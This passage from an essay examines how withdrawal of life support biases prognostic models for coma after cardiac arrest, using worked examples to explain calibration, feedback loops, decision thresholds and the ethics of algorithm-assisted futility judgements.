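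The outcomes of patients whose treatment continued suggest a much higher figure, but these patients were less badly injured. In the data that Shen and colleagues used, 726 of the 1,068 patients with a clear outcome (68%) regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Only 9% of those 726 had been in the most severe category on arrival, a coma with loss of brainstem reflexes. Among patients whose outcome was uncertain because of withdrawal, organ failure or a second arrest, 67% had been in that category, so it would make no sense to apply the 68% to them.

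In a matched comparison, researchers try to allow for such differences by pairing each patient who died after withdrawal with a similar patient who stayed on treatment. They use the second patient's outcome to estimate what would have happened to the first. This works if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors. If a doctor stopped treatment because of a scan that the researchers didn't have, the two patients were less alike than they appear, and the estimate of recovery is too high. So one in five is a reasonable figure for testing how easily the 1% could change, but it isn't an estimate for any real hospital.

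Some researchers have tried to estimate the false positive rate of single tests. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.7% for the nerve-stimulation test, close to the invented model's 8.7%. The Berlin study of late EEGs found no false positives for that test, though in a small sample. One reason for such a gap could be how often doctors act on the result. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that, among patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, doctors stopped life support in most or nearly all of those with a poor or very likely poor prognosis. In a hospital like that, a test would show almost no false positives even if it were wrong fairly often.

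For other brain injuries, the evidence shows how many deaths follow withdrawal, but not how many of those patients could have recovered. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients* is a retrospective study of moderate to severe head injury at two Dutch trauma centres. Of the 170 patients who died in hospital, 123 died after withdrawal. If one in five of those 123 would have recovered, that would be about 25 people, or 4% of all patients in the study. *Burying our mistakes* reports that up to 70% of deaths after acute brain injury result from withholding or withdrawing treatment, and that limits on treatment correlate strongly with doctors' predictions that survival is unlikely.

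*Favourable outcome in a subset of ultra-severe traumatic brain injury patients* found that a minority of patients at one centre recovered almost fully after scoring only 3 to 5 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where 3 is the lowest possible score. Those who recovered tended to be young, with no other serious illness and without fixed pupils in both eyes. Older patients whose pupils no longer react probably have a much lower chance of recovery, and doctors are also more likely to stop their treatment, so it would be wrong to apply the same recovery rate to them.

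### Filling in the missing outcomes

Developers have to decide how to handle patients whose prospects nobody knows. Schoeffer and colleagues call this problem label indeterminacy. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, and it is indeterminate when developers can obtain it in several ways and have no principled reason to prefer one.

They tested how much the choice matters with 2,676 patients from one American hospital. They knew the true outcome for 1,026, while the other 1,650 had died after withdrawal. For most of the 1,650, they had estimates from three members of the expert panel of the chance that the patient would have recovered. They built ten models that differed in how they handled the missing outcomes, and counted how many of the 1,650 each model gave a chance of recovery of 1% or less, a threshold that doctors often use when considering withdrawal. Six of the ten were:

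| Handling of patients who died after withdrawal | Main assumption | Given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | They resemble patients with known outcomes | 30.1% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to similar patients with known outcomes | The records explain why doctors withdrew | 31.0% |
| Count all of them as poor outcomes | Every withdrawal was correct | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient | The measure of similarity captures what matters | 23.4% |
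| Use the most hopeful expert's estimate | The most hopeful expert is right | 0.6% |
| Use the experts only where all of them saw a chance of 1% or less | Experts are right when they agree | 43.9% |

Among patients with known outcomes, the ten models performed almost equally well, with an area under the curve between 0.921 and 0.927. A developer who looked only at those patients would have no basis for choosing a model. Yet for 323 of the 1,650 patients (19.6%), at least one model gave a chance of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, so no single adjustment of the probabilities would make them agree. For one patient, the model that used the most hopeful expert's estimates gave a chance above 70%, while the model that copied the most similar patient's outcome gave less than 5%. For another patient, it was the other way round.

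According to Schoeffer and colleagues, counting every death after withdrawal of life support as a poor outcome is ubiquitous in biomedical research. The invented model's developers did the same. This is an odd choice for anyone who hopes to improve on doctors' decisions, because it assumes that doctors never withdrew life support by mistake.

A possible compromise is to give doubtful records less weight in training, for example by counting a death after withdrawal half as much as an outcome that doctors observed. This limits the damage from wrong labels without identifying them, but it also reduces what the model learns about the sickest patients, for whom a forecast matters most.

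A more elaborate method gives extra weight to patients who resemble those whose treatment was stopped. If doctors continued treatment in only one of five patients with a certain set of signs, the one with a known outcome counts five times. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that this fails when doctors always stop treatment for such patients, because there is nobody to count. It also fails when something outside the data, such as what the family said, affected the decision. Their data had both problems, and the reweighting hardly changed the result (31.0% against 30.1%).

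*Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data* (Shen, Elmer and Chen, 2023) instead treats withdrawal as a competing event, meaning one that prevents the others from happening. Its models estimate the chances of waking, of dying from another cause and of withdrawal, and update them as more EEG data arrive. To support a decision about withdrawal, the paper then calculates the chance of waking given that withdrawal doesn't happen. In a simplified, invented example, a patient has a 5% chance of waking, a 15% chance of dying from another cause and an 80% chance of withdrawal. Given that withdrawal doesn't happen, the chance of waking is 5 / (5 + 15), or 25%.

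This approach uses information from patients whom many earlier studies excluded, and it separates forecasts of doctors' behaviour from forecasts of recovery. In tests on 922 patients, models with all three events were at least as accurate as simpler ones. But the 25% is right only if patients whose treatment stopped would otherwise have woken as often as similar patients whose treatment continued, which no test on observed events can confirm.

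### Using experts' estimates of recovery

Expert estimates provide information about these patients that the outcome record cannot, but they take a lot of time to collect. The panel met in one-hour sessions over two years, usually discussing about four patients per session, and each expert entered an estimate independently. The experts often disagreed. They could also all be wrong in the same direction, since they too have spent their careers in a system where withdrawing life support keeps doctors from learning that a prognosis was wrong.

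Shen and colleagues therefore keep the two kinds of evidence separate, comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes where those exist and with the experts' average estimate where they don't. For real outcomes they use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of recovery and what happened, with recovery counted as 1 and a poor outcome as 0. Lower is better, and predicting a 50% chance of recovery for every patient would score 0.25.

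| Training of the model | Area under the curve | Brier score | Average distance from the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate weight on the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Heavy weight on the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The area under the curve hardly differed between the models, but the predicted probabilities differed greatly. The model trained only on known outcomes gave patients with uncertain outcomes fairly high chances of recovery, well above the experts' estimates. The model that gave heavy weight to the experts' estimates matched them closely but was much too pessimistic about patients who did recover, and its Brier score was worse than if it had given everyone a 50% chance. Even the moderate version was only slightly better than that baseline. Expert estimates help reveal this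 conflict, but these results don't justify using them in place of outcomes.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest showing doctors how much a prediction depends on arbitrary choices made in building the model. If ten versions of the invented model gave the 62-year-old woman chances between 0.5% and 15%, her doctors would learn that the flag depends on a guess about earlier patients. If all ten gave less than 1%, that would be more reassuring, although they could still share an error.

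### When the model starts to change outcomes

The withdrawals discussed so far happened before the model was built. Once doctors use the model, it can cause new withdrawals, and it may then score better on the usual checks. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its area under the curve stays the same or rises.

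Their hypothetical example concerns radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. To spare patients the side effects, a medical centre gives the treatment only to those with the longest survival predicted by a model. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. They die sooner as a result. The difference in survival between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours grows, and the model separates the two groups more accurately than before.

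The proof covers a simple setting with one treatment, one outcome and one yes-or-no characteristic of the patient. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose prediction is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors reserve treatment for patients with a good forecast, and treatment helps both groups at least a little, the area under the curve cannot fall. The policy is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that would have benefited.

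The corrected figures for the invented model show how this could happen with life support. Suppose a hospital continues treatment for all 500 patients, and 20 of the 182 flagged patients recover. For a yes-or-no flag, the area under the curve is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.76. The hospital then begins withdrawing life support from every flagged patient, and all 182 die, including the 20 who would have recovered. Those 20 deaths lower the measured false positive rate from 8.7% to zero and raise the area under the curve to 0.81.

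(The published proof excludes groups in which the outcome is certain, so it doesn't strictly cover a group in which everyone dies, but the arithmetic gives the same result.)

Real intensive care doesn't fit the proof's conditions exactly, because doctors already withdraw life support from some patients before any model is introduced, and models use many measurements. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to later work. "Harm" in the proof also means only a lower chance of the preferred outcome, regardless of whether the patient would have accepted the burden of treatment. Still, good accuracy after a hospital launches a model doesn't show that the model is safe. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the area under the curve by more than 0.1.

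They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has had no effect on outcomes. Either doctors treated patients as they had before, or they changed treatment only where it made no difference. In the example, a model that gave flagged patients an 11% chance of recovery would be right before the launch and wrong afterwards, when none survived. A hospital that checked only after the launch would prefer a model that gave them no chance, because it would be perfectly calibrated by then, even though it would have been wrong before.

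### Retraining and feedback loops

The damage can grow if developers retrain the model on outcomes that it influenced. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so from 2020 to 2025 they don't receive ECMO, and they die. Developers retrain the model on those deaths, and the prediction falls to 0%. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, nobody finds out, because no such patient receives it.

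The same could happen to the invented model. If its developers added a year of new records in which every flagged patient died after withdrawal, the data would seem to confirm that these patients never recover. Mertens and colleagues expect that such a loop would at best leave the original errors uncorrected, and at worst make the model increasingly likely to predict a poor outcome.

A feedback loop can also make a useful model look inaccurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop. When the hospital compares predictions with outcomes, the model seems to exaggerate the risk, although its warnings helped. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model is doing harm, and a hospital that withdrew it for that reason alone might be making a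 mistake.

One solution is to predict the outcome under a stated treatment. For the invented patient, the model would estimate her chance of recovery if life support continued for, say, another two weeks, rather than her chance under the hospital's usual practice, which includes withdrawal. Balcarcel and colleagues favour such models over those that ignore treatment. Ideally the data would come from randomised trials, but it is hard to imagine a trial that randomly assigns comatose patients to withdrawal. With ordinary records, developers again have to assume that they know everything that influenced the doctors.

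### Collecting more reliable outcomes

Delaying withdrawal gives more patients time to show whether they will wake. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, the protocol for EARLY-NEURO, bars doctors from withdrawing life support within 72 hours of the arrest solely because of a poor neurological prognosis. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for the TEMP-CARE trial, has a similar rule but allows exceptions, for example when an advance directive is found or several organs have failed irreversibly. A physician from outside the treating team makes the prognosis without knowing which trial treatment the patient received, and makes no recommendation about withdrawal.

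Such rules would delay many of the withdrawals at the American centre, but they wouldn't reveal every recovery, since some patients there woke only after the 72 hours. Once the waiting period ends, doctors withdraw life support from most patients with a poor prognosis, and no one can know whether those patients would have recovered. *Use of Prognostication Instruments* reports early limits on treatment even in about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

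Waiting weeks would give a clearer answer, but it could leave patients alive in a condition they would have refused. Mertens and colleagues write that continuing treatment just to check a credible poor prognosis is arguably harmful to the patient. That objection is much weaker if the family wants treatment to continue anyway. A time-limited trial can then serve the patient and give the hospital an outcome to learn from.

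Using data from countries where withdrawal is rare avoids part of this conflict, because doctors there continue treatment for their own reasons. Mertens and colleagues recommend collaborating with researchers in those countries. But patients there may have had shorter resuscitation attempts or less intensive care, so a poor outcome doesn't prove the same patient would have done badly elsewhere. A model trained only on those records might be too pessimistic for a well-equipped hospital.

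Studies can also select patients whose treatment continued in a country where withdrawal is common, as *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* did at German hospitals. Doctors in that study saw one patient recover despite two unfavourable signs, which is strong evidence that the signs can be wrong. The study is less suited to estimating how often they are wrong among all patients, because it leaves out those whose treatment doctors stopped early, who were probably the most severely injured.

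A silent trial tests a model on current patients without showing its results to the treating doctors. *Additional predictive value of optic nerve sheath diameter for neurological prognosis* used this design to test a measurement of the sheath around the optic nerve. The treating doctors decided about withdrawal without seeing the measurements. The researchers who later assessed the patients' recovery by telephone didn't know the measurements either.

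Hiding the new test's results from the treating doctors prevents the test from causing the outcome it predicts, but researchers do this less often than they should. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 prognostic studies reported that treating doctors were unaware of the results. Hiding the results doesn't prevent errors in the established tests from affecting the record, because doctors still use those tests to decide on withdrawal. It would also be wrong in some cases, since an EEG may reveal seizures that the doctors need to see and treat. Mertens and colleagues advise removing such patients from the analysis, or at least reporting that the doctors saw the data.

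For the invented hospital, a silent trial with a minimum wait before withdrawal would be better than either measure alone. The trial would still need to report deaths after withdrawal separately and show how the false positive rate changes under different assumptions about those deaths.

### Auditing withdrawals after the launch

Once the invented model is in use, the hospital should monitor how often doctors withdraw life support as well as how accurate the predictions are. In the original test, doctors withdrew life support from 90 of the 182 flagged patients (49%) and from 60 of the 318 others (19%). A rise to 80% among flagged patients after the launch would suggest that the flag was affecting decisions. The area under the curve might improve at the same time.

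The audit should also record how soon withdrawal happens and follow flagged patients whose treatment continues. If several of them wake, the hospital has direct evidence that the model is too pessimistic. If none wake, the result is weaker evidence about the model, particularly when there are few such patients or doctors continued treatment only in those with other favourable signs.

Death rates among patients who had life support withdrawn are almost useless for checking whether past withdrawals distorted the model. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* compared 39 withdrawals before a hospital began processing a blood test locally with 30 afterwards. All but one of the patients died in hospital, so mortality couldn't show whether decisions had improved. The study looked instead at whether the prognosis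 followed the guidelines. An audit of the invented model could likewise check whether doctors waited long enough, ruled out sedation and found two recognised signs. It could reveal a hasty withdrawal, but not whether the patient would have recovered.

A change after the launch may also have another cause, such as a new guideline or a different mix of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a cluster-randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen groups of clinicians access to the model. If those clinicians' patients do worse than the others, the model is the likely reason. Balcarcel and colleagues also regard randomised trials as the best evidence, but warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

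According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European regulators' documents on monitoring medical AI concentrate on predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues note that the TRIPOD+AI guideline doesn't require developers to explain how predictions and the treatment that follows could affect a model's later accuracy. So a hospital that wants to know how many deaths after withdrawal were counted as correct predictions when a model was tested will probably have to ask the developers.

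## Going from a probability to a decision

Suppose the hospital gets its answer from the developers and trusts the corrected figures. The 62-year-old woman's doctors then know roughly how likely she is to recover, but whether that chance is worth pursuing depends on how much recovery would matter to her and how bad she would find the life she might have instead. A prediction includes neither, so it can justify withdrawal only together with a judgement about values.

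### How small a chance is worth pursuing

Suppose a patient kept on life support will either recover or survive in a state she would reject. Let death after withdrawal have a value of zero, recovery a value of *B*, and survival in the rejected state a value of −*C*, where *B* and *C* are positive. If the chance of recovery is *p*, the average value of continuing is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. Continuing is therefore better than withdrawing when *p* is above the threshold *C*/(*B* + *C*).

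Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters. The table shows three invented patients who differ only in that ratio. It uses two chances of recovery, 1.1% from the model's original test and 11% after correcting for hidden recoveries.

| Patient | *B* : *C* | Threshold | Chance of 1.1% | Chance of 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 : 1 | 1% | Continue | Continue |
| Second | 9 : 1 | 10% | Withdraw | Continue |
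| Third | 4 : 1 | 20% | Withdraw | Withdraw |

Correcting the model's error rate changes the decision only for the second patient. If *C* is one unit, continuing is worth −0.89 units to her at 1.1% (0.011 × 9 − 0.989) and +0.10 at 11% (0.11 × 9 − 0.89). The first and third patients would disagree about treatment at either figure because they value the outcomes differently, so better data could not settle their disagreement.

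The first patient's 1.1% chance of recovery is just above her threshold. That figure is based on only two recoveries, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.9%. Continuing would leave her 0.9 units worse off if the chance is 0.1%, but withdrawing would leave her 2.9 units worse off if it is 3.9%, so the uncertainty gives her some extra reason to continue.

This calculation is a version of the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer devised for deciding when to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. With *C* in place of *H*, this is the same fraction. According to *Rational decision making in medicine*, the threshold connects evidence, which comes in degrees, with a yes-or-no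 decision.

The arithmetic also works backwards, so anyone who chooses a cut-off also chooses how much worse one error is than the other. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold for treating a disease, which implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating unnecessarily. Doctors who consider withdrawal once the chance of recovery falls to 1% are likewise treating the loss of a recovery as 99 times as bad as survival in a state the patient would reject, whether or not they think of it that way.

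Some people seem to have values like the first patient's. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* cites data suggesting that many Americans want life-saving treatment if it has at least a 1% chance of leading to a state they find acceptable. It also cites a national survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

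Other answers are much further apart. Zink, Horvath and Stadlbauer (2021), in *When is it considered reasonable to start a risky and uncomfortable treatment*, asked 1,052 people, most of them Austrian and most of them health professionals, what chance of survival would justify such a treatment during a life-threatening illness. The answers ran from 0% to 100%. When deciding for themselves, 71% wanted a chance above 33%. Under the formula, that would mean they considered recovery less than about twice as good as the bad outcome is bad. It's doubtful that so many people hold that view, since the question was about starting a treatment and respondents may have thought mainly of its risks. Still, the survey doesn't support a single cut-off that a hospital could apply to everyone.

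Guideline panels have still had to judge what most people would want. Mainali, Fontaine and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically ill Adults with Acute Ischemic Stroke*, report their panel's view that most people would prefer a long period of uncertainty to a wrong prediction that leads to the death of someone who could have recovered reasonably well. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically ill Adults with Status Epilepticus*, on prolonged seizures, takes the same position but notes that values vary greatly. This general preference is a good reason to require strong evidence before predicting a poor outcome. It doesn't determine how a particular patient would weigh recovery against years of severe disability, and Mainali and colleagues recommend basing shared decisions on the outcomes that patient would accept.

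### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out patients who die despite continued treatment, and there are many of them. Suppose the second patient has a 5% chance of recovery, a 15% chance of survival in a state she would reject and an 80% chance of dying despite treatment (again, invented figures). If dying later is no worse for her than dying now, continuing is worth 0.05 × 9 − 0.15 × 1 = +0.30 units, although 5% is below her threshold of 10%. If the extra time in intensive care makes a later death half a unit worse, the total falls to −0.10. Her doctors couldn't do this calculation from the invented model's flag alone, because the flag doesn't separate death from severe disability.

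Survival with a brain injury also covers states that people value very differently, and a single number for *C* hides those differences. *Citizen attitudes to non-treatment decision making*, a Norwegian survey paper, cites a study of European health professionals in which 66% agreed with withdrawal for patients in a vegetative state, but only 28% for patients in a minimally conscious state. For themselves, 82% would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state, and 67% would not want it in a minimally conscious state. *Intensive care doctors and nurses personal preferences for Intensive Care*, an Australian study, varied the loss of independence, cognitive disability, the burden on others, the length of hospital treatment and the likelihood of death to find the point at which people would choose to die rather than continue treatment.

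For some people, *C* isn't a harm. A patient who believes that life is worth preserving in any condition would prefer unconscious survival to death, so no chance of recovery is too small to justify continuing life support. Another patient may have refused prolonged ventilation in a valid advance directive, and her doctors can respect that refusal without using a formula.

The formula also treats the decision as final, but a team that continues treatment can decide again next week. For the third patient, whose chance of recovery is 11%, continuing indefinitely is worth −0.45 units. Suppose that within five days a quarter of such patients show a favourable sign, which raises their chance of recovery to 35%, while the chance for the rest falls to 3%. The average is still 11%. If her doctors wait and then continue only if the sign appears, the plan is worth 0.25 × (0.35 × 4 − 0.65), or about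 +0.19 units, before subtracting the burden of the five days. A time-limited trial is therefore better than immediate withdrawal if that burden is less than 0.19 units. This calculation assumes that she will still depend on life support on the fifth day. If she has started breathing without the ventilator by then, she may survive in a state she would have rejected.

Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the probabilities and the values must also be independent of each other. Intensive care records can violate this condition. If doctors withdrew life support from earlier patients because they thought the likely quality of life was too poor, that judgement has already lowered the recorded chance of recovery. Applying a threshold to that chance then counts the judgement twice.

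Doctors will rarely know exactly how much a patient values recovery relative to avoiding a state she would reject, but they may not need to. At an 11% chance of recovery, continuing is better if recovery matters to her more than about 8 times as much as avoiding that state. At 1.1%, it has to matter more than about 90 times as much. A surrogate who knew her well might be able to say that she would have taken almost any chance, or that she dreaded dependence more than death, and either answer could be enough to decide.

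### A system that predicts what colleagues would do

A recommendation such as "consider withdrawal" depends on how outcomes are weighted, even if the doctor never sees the weights. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* warns that most algorithms recommend whatever maximises life expectancy, although a patient may prefer the treatment that causes the least pain. A research team in Amsterdam instead took its weights from doctors' choices.

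Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, invited 75 intensive care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals, and 36 of them (48%) completed the experiment. Each judged 25 invented cases and chose between continuing life support, continuing for a one-week time-limited trial, and withdrawing it. The cases varied in 12 factors:

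- age, frailty at hospital admission and life expectancy before the illness;
- whether the patient was deteriorating or merely not improving, how much the patient was suffering, and how much longer the patient was likely to need intensive care;
- expected lasting impairment of the heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and digestive system;
- whether the patient or family would find the expected physical disabilities acceptable.

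The team then used a regression model to estimate how much each factor influenced the 900 choices. The most influential factors were age, the patient's or family's values, expected heart and lung impairment, and frailty. The expected length of stay had no significant effect. Brain impairment had relatively little influence, perhaps because doctors relied on the patient's or family's values to judge whether a neurological outcome was acceptable.

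A doctor enters the patient's details into the system and sees the percentage of colleagues expected to choose each option. In the published example, 9% would continue life support. The system shows factors that favour continuing in green and factors that favour withdrawing in red, with a stronger shade for a larger effect.

The published weights allow a rough estimate of what the system would show for the invented woman. The experiment used ages of 40, 55, 70 and 85, of which 55 is nearest to hers. Suppose she was fit before her arrest and isn't improving, and that her doctors expect severe brain impairment, tube feeding, moderate lung impairment and mild heart impairment.

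| Case | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55, disability possibly acceptable | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| Aged 55, disability most likely unacceptable | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| Aged 85, disability possibly acceptable | 24% | 40% | 36% |

Making her 30 years older shifts the predicted choices slightly more than learning that she would probably reject the disability. Frailty and earlier life expectancy are the same in all three rows, so they can't explain the difference. The doctors may have believed that older patients recover less well or that they have less to lose. The weights don't show which, and Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain why a factor matters. The percentages are approximate because the model assumes that every 15 years of age has the same effect, but further analysis suggested otherwise.

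None of the 12 factors is a probability of recovery. The doctor enters the expected impairment as if it were certain, so raising the chance of recovery from 1.1% to 11% would change the result only if the doctor also changed that entry. The invented prognostic model gives a probability but doesn't include any values. Even using both, the doctors wouldn't know the lowest chance of recovery at which this patient would want life support continued.

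The system has other limits. The participants worked in two urban teaching hospitals under Dutch law, and the cases didn't specify a disease, so they weren't specific to coma after cardiac arrest. Each case described a single moment, whereas real teams watch how a patient responds over days. The two hospitals didn't differ significantly, but the 10 fellows gave frailty much more weight than the 26 specialists did, so a group with more fellows would have produced different percentages for frail patients.

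Four of the paper's eleven authors also have commercial ties to Councyl, the Delft company that developed the technology. One owns the company, another co-founded it and two work for it. The two employees carried out the analysis with Thoral. The paper declares these ties, and the team has published its data and code, so others can check the weights. But the study only built the system and didn't test whether doctors make better decisions with it. People with no stake in the company should do that.

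### Whether agreement among doctors is a reason

The Amsterdam system predicts doctors' choices rather than recommending one, but a doctor who reads that only 9% of colleagues would continue treatment could easily take that as a recommendation. Thoral and colleagues recognise that the system may reinforce majority opinion, which is partly why they chose to display percentages rather than advice.

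Agreement about a fact can be good evidence. If 30 doctors independently conclude that a patient will never wake, they are more likely to be right than one doctor alone, unless they share a mistake. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, describes a survey in which doctors with enough experience of rehabilitation more often expected a good outcome and chose to continue treatment. A group of intensive care doctors could therefore agree on a pessimistic view partly because few of them see how patients do months later.

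Doctors' agreement about which lives are worth prolonging is weaker evidence, because they have no special authority on that question. In *Withholding and withdrawing life-sustaining treatment*, Rydvall and Lynöe (2008) presented the same case of a severely ill patient to Swedish doctors and members of the public, and 82.3% of the doctors would withhold treatment, compared with 40.2% of the public. But Thoral and colleagues cite other choice experiments in which the public was more willing than doctors and nurses to withdraw life support, and they recommend testing their own model with the public and patient groups. Either way, the view of a large majority of doctors may not reflect what patients want.

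A better argument for consulting colleagues is fairness, since a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty. In interviews with 19 Swedish specialists, presented at the *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine* (2020), respondents said that an outcome one doctor found acceptable could be unacceptable to another. *Variability in the pediatric intensivists' threshold for withdrawal/limitation of life support* surveyed 204 nurses, many of whom thought that doctors differed over what chance of survival or quality of life was worth pursuing. However, if every doctor applied the majority's values, that consistent treatment would still be wrong for a patient who disagreed with them.

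*Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care* proposes a more useful response to such variation. Doctors who know that their peers would offer a treatment should arguably offer it too, or at least tell the patient or surrogate that opinions differ. On this view, the 9% is the important part of the Amsterdam example because it suggests that some competent doctors would continue treatment, and a family that wants this has an interest in knowing it.

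### What an algorithm's output can contribute

In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) argue that AI may inform judgements about futility, but that doctors or courts must retain final responsibility and consider everything relevant. The paper is a philosophical review, which they describe as largely theoretical.

They see a role for AI in both kinds of futility judgement. For quantitative futility, a model could estimate the chance of benefit more accurately than doctors do. If a profession has already agreed on a cut-off below which doctors may refuse treatment, a better estimate gives doctors firmer grounds for applying it. But the model can't determine what the cut-off should be. Prince and colleagues consider cut-offs such as 1% or 0.1% arbitrary, and note that a patient may reasonably want a treatment with a very low chance of success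 when the alternative is certain death.

For qualitative futility, software could help identify what the patient and the doctors each hope to achieve, and whether they disagree about the facts or about what matters. In the invented case, if the woman's son believes she has a 50% chance of waking, an accurate prognosis might resolve the dispute. If he accepts the 1.1% figure and says she would have wanted to take that chance, repeating it won't help.

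Prince and colleagues also suggest that a hospital could survey its community about when withdrawal is justified and use a model to compare a family's request with the results. This would be fairer than relying on doctors' opinions alone, since it includes people who may one day be patients. The survey by Zink and colleagues suggests the results would often show wide disagreement. Even a clear majority would at most help show whether a request was unusual, and an unusual request can still be reasonable.

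According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, AI offers an opportunity to state the values behind a decision instead of leaving them unspoken or solely to doctors. A hospital that wanted its system to recommend withdrawal below a 1% chance of recovery would have to write down that threshold, and families and ethics committees could then challenge it.

The flag could help justify withdrawing the invented woman's life support if three other conditions were met. Her doctors would need evidence that the estimated chance of recovery was reliable for a patient like her. They would need good reason to think she would find that chance too small to justify what she would have to endure. And they would have to conclude that waiting longer was unlikely to change either judgment enough to be worth the added burden on her. An algorithm's recommendation to withdraw wouldn't remove any of these requirements,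 because its threshold reflects someone else's values unless the team has set it for her.

This reasoning applies to withdrawing life support in the patient's own interest. If she would have wanted to continue however small her chance of recovery, a team that wanted to stop would need another reason, such as the needs of other patients. The team shouldn't present that reason as a prediction about her.

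### Group statistics and opaque judgements

A common objection to using a model is that the 1.1% describes a group, whereas the doctors are deciding about one woman, who will either recover or not. Djulbegovic and colleagues reply that nobody can know how a treatment will turn out for one person, so individual decisions have to rest on data from groups. A doctor who relies on experience is also drawing on a group of past patients, but a smaller one that the doctor remembers imperfectly. Rejecting statistics because they describe groups would therefore mean rejecting most clinical judgement as well.

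The objection is more convincing when the patient differs from the group. *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and hospital medicine* notes that the quality of a model's answer depends partly on how similar the patient is to those in its data. In stroke care, for example, a severity score on admission strongly predicts a poor outcome, but most studies measured it before doctors had reopened the blocked artery. Mainali and colleagues report that 32% of patients with the most severe scores who had the clot removed were independent after 90 days. A prediction for those patients based on the average for severe strokes would have been far too pessimistic.

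Another worry is that people cannot understand how a black-box model reached its output. Prince and colleagues take this seriously because poor communication about prognosis and the real reason for withdrawal often contributes to disputes over futility. But they reply that doctors' judgements can be opaque too, since a doctor may be unable to say what led to a conclusion and may construct an explanation afterwards. They also argue that greater accuracy can sometimes outweigh a lack of explanation, particularly if it helps patients make decisions that match their values.

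That reply is reasonable for predictions, up to a point. A hospital can test an opaque prediction against outcomes, as long as past withdrawals haven't biased the records. But the team can also ask a doctor whether sedation might explain an almost flat EEG, and the doctor can look again. With a black-box model, the team may not be able to tell whether sedation influenced the result. Prince and colleagues note that at least one explainable model has predicted deaths accurately among patients on ventilators, so hospitals may not have to give up explanations to gain accuracy.

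The reply doesn't work for recommendations. There is no record of correct decisions to test "withdraw" against, because whether the decision was correct depends partly on the patient's values. If nobody can see the reasons for a recommendation, a family can't tell whether it reflects the patient's injury or her age. The Amsterdam system is better in this respect because its colours show how much age contributed, so anyone who thinks age should count for less can object.

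### Bias and hidden rationing

A model trained on past care can reproduce unfair treatment. Several of the Swedish specialists thought that people on the margins of society, especially those who misuse drugs, were at risk of having their treatment limited. If doctors withdrew life support from such patients too early, the records would show few of them recovering, and a model trained on those records could predict that similar patients are unlikely to recover.

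Prince and colleagues reply that doctors are already biased, and that it is easier to examine a model for bias than a person, who may be unaware of their own. Developers can also leave characteristics such as race out of a model, but other data may act as a proxy for them. The comparison with doctors is fair only if someone does examine the model. A biased doctor affects the patients in one unit, whereas a hospital group could apply a biased model to all its patients.

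Some unfairness remains even in a careful design. Prince and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that a model generally can't be well calibrated for two groups and also make errors at the same rates in both, if the groups have different outcomes. With the invented model, even when error rates are the same, a flagged patient's chance of a poor outcome depends on how common poor outcomes are in the hospital, and the same would be true of two groups of patients in one hospital. The hospital could set separate cut-offs for the groups to make those chances more similar, but the error rates would then differ. Someone has to choose between these forms of fairness and explain the choice.

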